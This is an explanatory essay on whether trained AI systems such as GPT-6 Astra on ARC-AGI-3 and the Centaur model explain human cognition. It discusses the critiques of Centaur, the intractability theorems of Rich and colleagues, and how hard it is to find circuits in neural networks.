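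ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so it also tests exploration and planning. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects it to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

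The second harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score on the standard harness can therefore result from the loss of earlier reasoning as well as from difficulty working out the game.

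With the standard harness, Astra was cheaper to run overall when it reasoned longer at each move. Its run at the highest level of reasoning cost about $26,000, while its run without reasoning cost almost $50,000 and scored only 35.2%. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human volunteers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. This is strong evidence that it can learn a new game from little experience. But the number of actions doesn't measure how much Astra computed before each one. The scores also can't show how its computation grows with problem size, because the games weren't designed as larger and larger versions of the same task. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't regard the result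 as proof of general intelligence.

In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. This resembles what Bylander expected of planning research, where he thought many special methods would replace general planners. Here a single system wrote the special methods as it needed them. Each method may be tractable, but it is harder to say how the effort of finding the right one grows as the games become more complicated.

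### Human and machine categories

Chen Shani and colleagues compared human categories with those of language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. The researchers grouped words by these numbers and compared the groups with human categories from classic experiments. The broad categories matched fairly well, but the models captured finer distinctions less well, such as people's judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models also compressed information more than people did, losing detail.

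This is somewhat at odds with Pothos and Chater's proposal that people prefer the grouping with the shortest description. If people keep detail that a more compact system would discard, something besides a preference for short descriptions must also guide them. However, the two studies measured compression differently, and Pothos and Chater used abstract shapes instead of familiar words.

The comparison provides little evidence about the harder problem of working out which categories there are. The models had learned from text in which people already use words such as "bird" and "furniture", so they didn't have to discover these categories from unlabelled things. Grouping the words afterwards is fast if the program only needs a reasonable grouping rather than the best one. The heavy computation happened earlier, during training, and comparing finished categories doesn't measure it.

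A better test would use unfamiliar items, like the box of shells, and increase their number. Researchers could ask for three categories with certain pairs kept apart, like the host's guests at three tables, to include provably hard cases. They could record how often the models find a valid sorting and how many tokens they use as items are added. Choosing the pairs at random would test how well the models search, while taking them from real collections of shells, plants or tools would show whether the hard cases occur in practice.

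## Does a trained system that performs well explain the capacity?

A language model that quickly sorted thousands of unfamiliar shells into sensible groups would be able to form categories. It might not group things as people do, and even if it did, we might not know how the model or people do it. The tour experiments illustrate these differences. A route-planning program can find the shortest tour of 120 points, which people usually can't. A network trained on thousands of hand-drawn tours might predict the tour a volunteer will draw, including its detours. A theory of the capacity would specify which tour people draw for each arrangement of points and explain how a brain can find it so quickly.

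Machine learning could supply the program or the network without the theory. But a system that performs well can be evidence about tractability. Any program that runs in polynomial time computes a tractable function, so a fast system that really had a general capacity would prove that some tractable function covers it, even if nobody could identify that function. Large language models run in polynomial time. Rosenbloom (2025) observes in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* that neither running nor training them involves a combinatorial search. He suggests that they may need so much data partly because they can't work through combinations internally.

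Such a system would refute anyone who thought a tractable account was impossible. But it wouldn't be the account that van Rooij and Guest say is missing, because nobody could yet state what it computes. We would also need evidence that it had the whole capacity, and any set of tests covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

### Predicting, performing and building

Van Rooij and Guest compare systems that predict behaviour to tide tables. People could predict the tides long before anyone explained them by the moon's gravity, and sailors still look up high water in tables that contain no explanation. A huge table of situations and likely responses would likewise predict what people do without explaining how they think.

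A tide table can still hold clues to what causes the tides. High tide comes about 50 minutes later each day, and so does the moon's passage overhead, so someone who studied the table could guess that the moon was involved. But no table could list every situation people meet. A compact program that predicts behaviour in new situations must have captured some regularity, although it may not be one that interests psychologists.

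They also argue from the difference between a task and a capacity. A network that perfectly predicts how people choose between two slot machines in a laboratory may have no workable method for planning a year's spending.

Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues also reject what they call makeism, the idea that if thinking is computation, engineers can build a mind in practice and will explain it by doing so. They use the Ingenia theorem to argue that engineers can't build one in practice. They also argue that building one wouldn't explain it, because different mechanisms can compute the same function. For example, an engineer who builds a machine that multiplies by repeated addition hasn't discovered how children multiply.

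Building a system explains something when the builders understand their design. The designers of the Structure-Mapping Engine wrote its rules, so they could say why it paired the sun with the nucleus. Engineers who train a network choose its data and training method but not the procedure it learns, and they usually don't know what that procedure is.

### Why train a model of the mind?

Some supporters of trained models think that prediction isn't enough. Carvalho and Lampinen want models that solve the problems people face in natural settings, and they also want to understand the principles by which the models do so.

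*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for training to contribute to explanation. In meta-learning, engineers train a network on many learning problems until it is good at learning new ones. The paper's example is a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose the average lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayesian inference then predicts 13.8 cm, slightly less than the average of the three, because most species are smaller. A network trained on many simulated species learns to make nearly the same predictions, although nobody programmed the calculation into it.

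This can help explain why people learn as they do, because researchers choose the simulated world and can change it. If a network makes the same errors as people only after training on mostly small insects, that is evidence about what people expect, even if nobody can interpret the network's parameters.

The paper also claims that meta-learning can produce approximately optimal learners where exact Bayesian inference is intractable. But approximating Bayesian inference is also NP-hard in general, so a fast network almost certainly can't come close to the right answer on every input. The paper mentions no theorem that training will find the best network, and says only that the results are often close in practice. Where they aren't close, a theorist still has to find out what the network computes instead.

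### Centaur

The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected the results of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They rewrote every experiment as text and called the collection Psych-101. One passage, for example, explains that the participant has to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, then lists each choice and the points it earned.

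Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, with a small set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. Its developers trained only the added parameters, and only to predict the participants' choices. Training took about five days on one chip.

They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that were not in the training data. Their measure, the average log-likelihood, depends on the probability a model gives to the choice each person made. The table shows this as a typical probability (the geometric mean), so higher is better.

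| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur predicted new participants better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments where both were tested. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The result in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model generalised badly to a third option, whereas Centaur's training data, Psych-101, already included tasks with more than three options. The logical reasoning test was the furthest from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had left all such studies out of Psych-101. The extra training improved predictions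 more on this test than in any other row, although Centaur still gave people's answers a typical probability of only 19%.

Predicting someone's next choice from her earlier ones is easier than behaving like a person from the start. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play three games using its own earlier choices as the history. In a slot-machine game, its average reward was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another game, its runs showed the same mixture of learning strategies as the volunteers' runs.

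Centaur's internal numbers also predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, but in a study where people read short sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007. Van Rooij and Guest think such correlations show little about how a mind works, even when they are large. The parts of a digital clock correlate with the parts of an analogue one because both keep time, but they work differently.

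### What do Centaur's predictions depend on?

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) changed the text Centaur received in the four tasks on which it had done best. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. Another kept only the sequence of keys the person had pressed. A third replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

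Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. Given only the key presses, it did better than they did on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

An invented example shows how well such patterns can predict choices. Suppose a person repeats her previous choice 80% of the time. A program that uses only this tendency, and no information about the task, gives her choices a typical probability of 61%. That is higher than the specialised models' average of 57% in the table. People do tend to repeat choices, but this doesn't explain how anyone learns which trees grow best in which garden, one of the four tasks.

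Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by separating the task from the history of choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when it wasn't given the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when it couldn't see earlier choices.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than the other changes, because Centaur was meant to predict what real participants did, and the text showed that they had been pressing other keys. Anyone trying to predict them would have ignored the instruction to press J. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it uses some of the information about the task. Liu and Ding say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

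Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's study by the time the article appeared. Their best available defence is in the original paper, where Centaur predicted people's behaviour in new experiments and played games by itself. Liu and Ding didn't examine those results. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks aren't enough to refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof.

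Other critics would object even if Centaur used every word of the instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. Binz and colleagues found that in one set of economic games Centaur, like the human volunteers, was much better at predicting human players (64% correct) than artificial ones (35%). This shows that Centaur had specialised in people, but it doesn't answer the objection that the same training method could just as easily have produced a specialist in something else.

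*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment. This is a serious fault for a question about tractability, because a theory has to work within a person's limited memory and time. A model without those limits can match a person's answers by means the person couldn't use.

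Part of the dispute is about what Binz and colleagues claimed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that they consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory and treat its match with behaviour as a sign of shared mechanisms. The *Nature* paper by Binz and colleagues more cautiously calls turning the model into a unified theory "the next step".

### Can machines write readable models?

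Binz and colleagues tried this next step on one experiment. Participants saw two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts, and chose the one they preferred. The best expert was right 90% of the time and the worst 60%. The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked it to explain how people were choosing. It suggested that participants picked the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the best expert.

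The researchers turned this into a formal model, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 on their measure, where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the new model didn't. In all of them, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the score fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

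This is the best evidence that a model like Centaur can help explain behaviour. The final model is short enough to read, and it uses the experts' ratings, so Centaur's success in this experiment probably didn't come only from patterns in the sequence of choices. However, the researchers noticed the pattern and wrote the final rule themselves. The problem was also small enough for a table to hold an answer for every case, because two products with four ratings each allow only 256 combinations.

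Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs that predict choices, scored each program on real data, and gave the best ones back to the language model to improve. The data came from experiments in which humans, rats and fruit flies chose repeatedly between a few options and learned which ones brought rewards. For each species, the method found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best models scientists had written, and people could read the programs as hypotheses about how that species learns.

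A readable program has an obvious advantage over Centaur. If it predicts well only because one of its lines repeats the last choice, anyone can see that line. But learning which of a few options brings rewards takes very little computation, so nearly any model a scientist would write for it is already tractable. Nobody has shown that the method can find a readable model of how people plan a career or compare two wars, where the hard part is keeping the model both general and fast.

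### Is there a general method for finding theories?

In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) ask whether any efficient procedure could turn observations into explanations. They imagine a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, whose observations contain no errors. Each observation pairs a situation with something a person did in it, as in Ingenia's data. Conjectura also has a theoretical language, which determines the kinds of explanation she will consider.

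The *Abductive Inference* problem takes as input a set of observations and a maximum length K. The output is a description in Conjectura's language, no longer than K, of a function consistent with the observations, or "none" if no such description exists.

Rich and colleagues prove that if descriptions can be any length, then for some languages no algorithm can solve this problem, however much time it has. If length is limited, an algorithm can try every description, but for some languages no polynomial-time algorithm exists (given the usual assumptions). This is true even if the language describes only tractable functions, and even if an explanation has to fit only half of the observations. But checking a proposed explanation is fast. Rich and colleagues also prove matching results for explanations that give an algorithm instead of a function.

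A simple machine illustrates the difference between finding and checking. It has ten states, each producing one of two behaviours. In each state, either of two inputs moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. There are about 10^23 such machines. A computer can check any one of them against a thousand observations almost instantly, but E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether some machine with a given number of states fits the observations is NP-complete.

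These theorems face the same worst-case objection as the Ingenia theorem. They rule out a fast procedure that works for every set of observations and every language, but the observations psychologists make may be easy cases. Rich and colleagues anticipate a related objection from a scientist who considers only one type of explanation. They reply that the problem is intractable even for systems with few states and simple rules, and that human cognition is surely more complex. But a richer language can make it easier to find an explanation that fits, just as rewriting a rule from "or" to "and" made it easy to learn.

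The definition of "consistent" also matters. In the basic version, a function lists the behaviours possible in each situation, and is consistent if every observed behaviour is on the list. A theory that people might do anything at any time is very short and consistent with all observations. The hard cases must therefore come from languages that can't express such an empty theory within the limit. A realistic version would need a standard for what makes an explanation informative. The stock reply in Ingenia's case raises a similar problem.

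Conjectura also can't run new experiments, as real scientists can. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that an algorithm can identify machines like the one above in polynomial time if it can choose which inputs to try and receives a counterexample whenever its proposed machine is wrong. So a problem that is hard to solve from fixed data isn't necessarily hard for someone who can run experiments. Psychologists can choose their experiments, and failed predictions give them some counterexamples. But Angluin's result doesn't make psychology easy, because psychologists can't count on finding a counterexample to every wrong theory, and a mind is far larger than these machines.

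Rich and colleagues advise cognitive scientists to tolerate many different approaches, because no fixed procedure, or fixed number of procedures working in parallel, can be relied on to find good explanations. Their theorems support this advice. Van Rooij and Guest go further and cite the same work to claim that cognitive science can't be automated. But Rich and colleagues assume that scientists' thinking is tractable too, so the theorems apply to people as much as to machines and give no reason to expect a person to propose better theories than a program does. Because checking is fast, the theorems also allow for methods like Castro and colleagues', which propose a model, test it and try again without any guarantee of success.

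### Reading an explanation out of a network

If a trained network behaves like a person, researchers could skip the behavioural data and look for the explanation inside the network. One common approach is to search for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour by itself. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) analysed how hard such searches are in a simple type of network, where signals pass through one layer of units after another.

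Suppose a network with 1,000 units classifies a picture as a lemon, and a researcher wants to find the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that still produces this output when all the others are off. There are far too many sets of even ten units to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem and many related ones are intractable. Several remain intractable even when features such as the size of the circuit are small, or when the researcher will accept an approximate answer. These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier to analyse than the ones in the proofs.

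They also found less ambitious questions that can be answered quickly. One is to find a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one indispensable unit. The full network outputs "lemon". If it doesn't with every unit off, then switching the units off one at a time in a fixed order must change the answer at some point. A researcher can find such a change in about ten tests by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. The units still on just before the change form the circuit, and the next unit in the order is the indispensable one. Most of the circuit may be unnecessary, so this is a poor description of how the network works, but it identifies a unit that the researcher can switch off to change the behaviour.

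Looking inside a brain may be no easier. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025) argue that computational complexity may help explain why neuroscientists have found so few reliable links between behaviour and brain measurements.

Even a complete explanation of a network would not necessarily explain how people think. Rosenbloom credits Centaur with combining breadth and accuracy but says it lacks lawfulness, meaning that what it has learned doesn't take the form of coherent general principles. He adds that explaining such a system gives us, at best, a theory of the system. If researchers found the circuit Centaur uses to predict that a gambler will stay with the same slot machine, they would know why Centaur made that prediction. To find out whether the gambler decides the same way, they could look for a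 situation in which the circuit makes an unusual mistake and see whether she makes it too.
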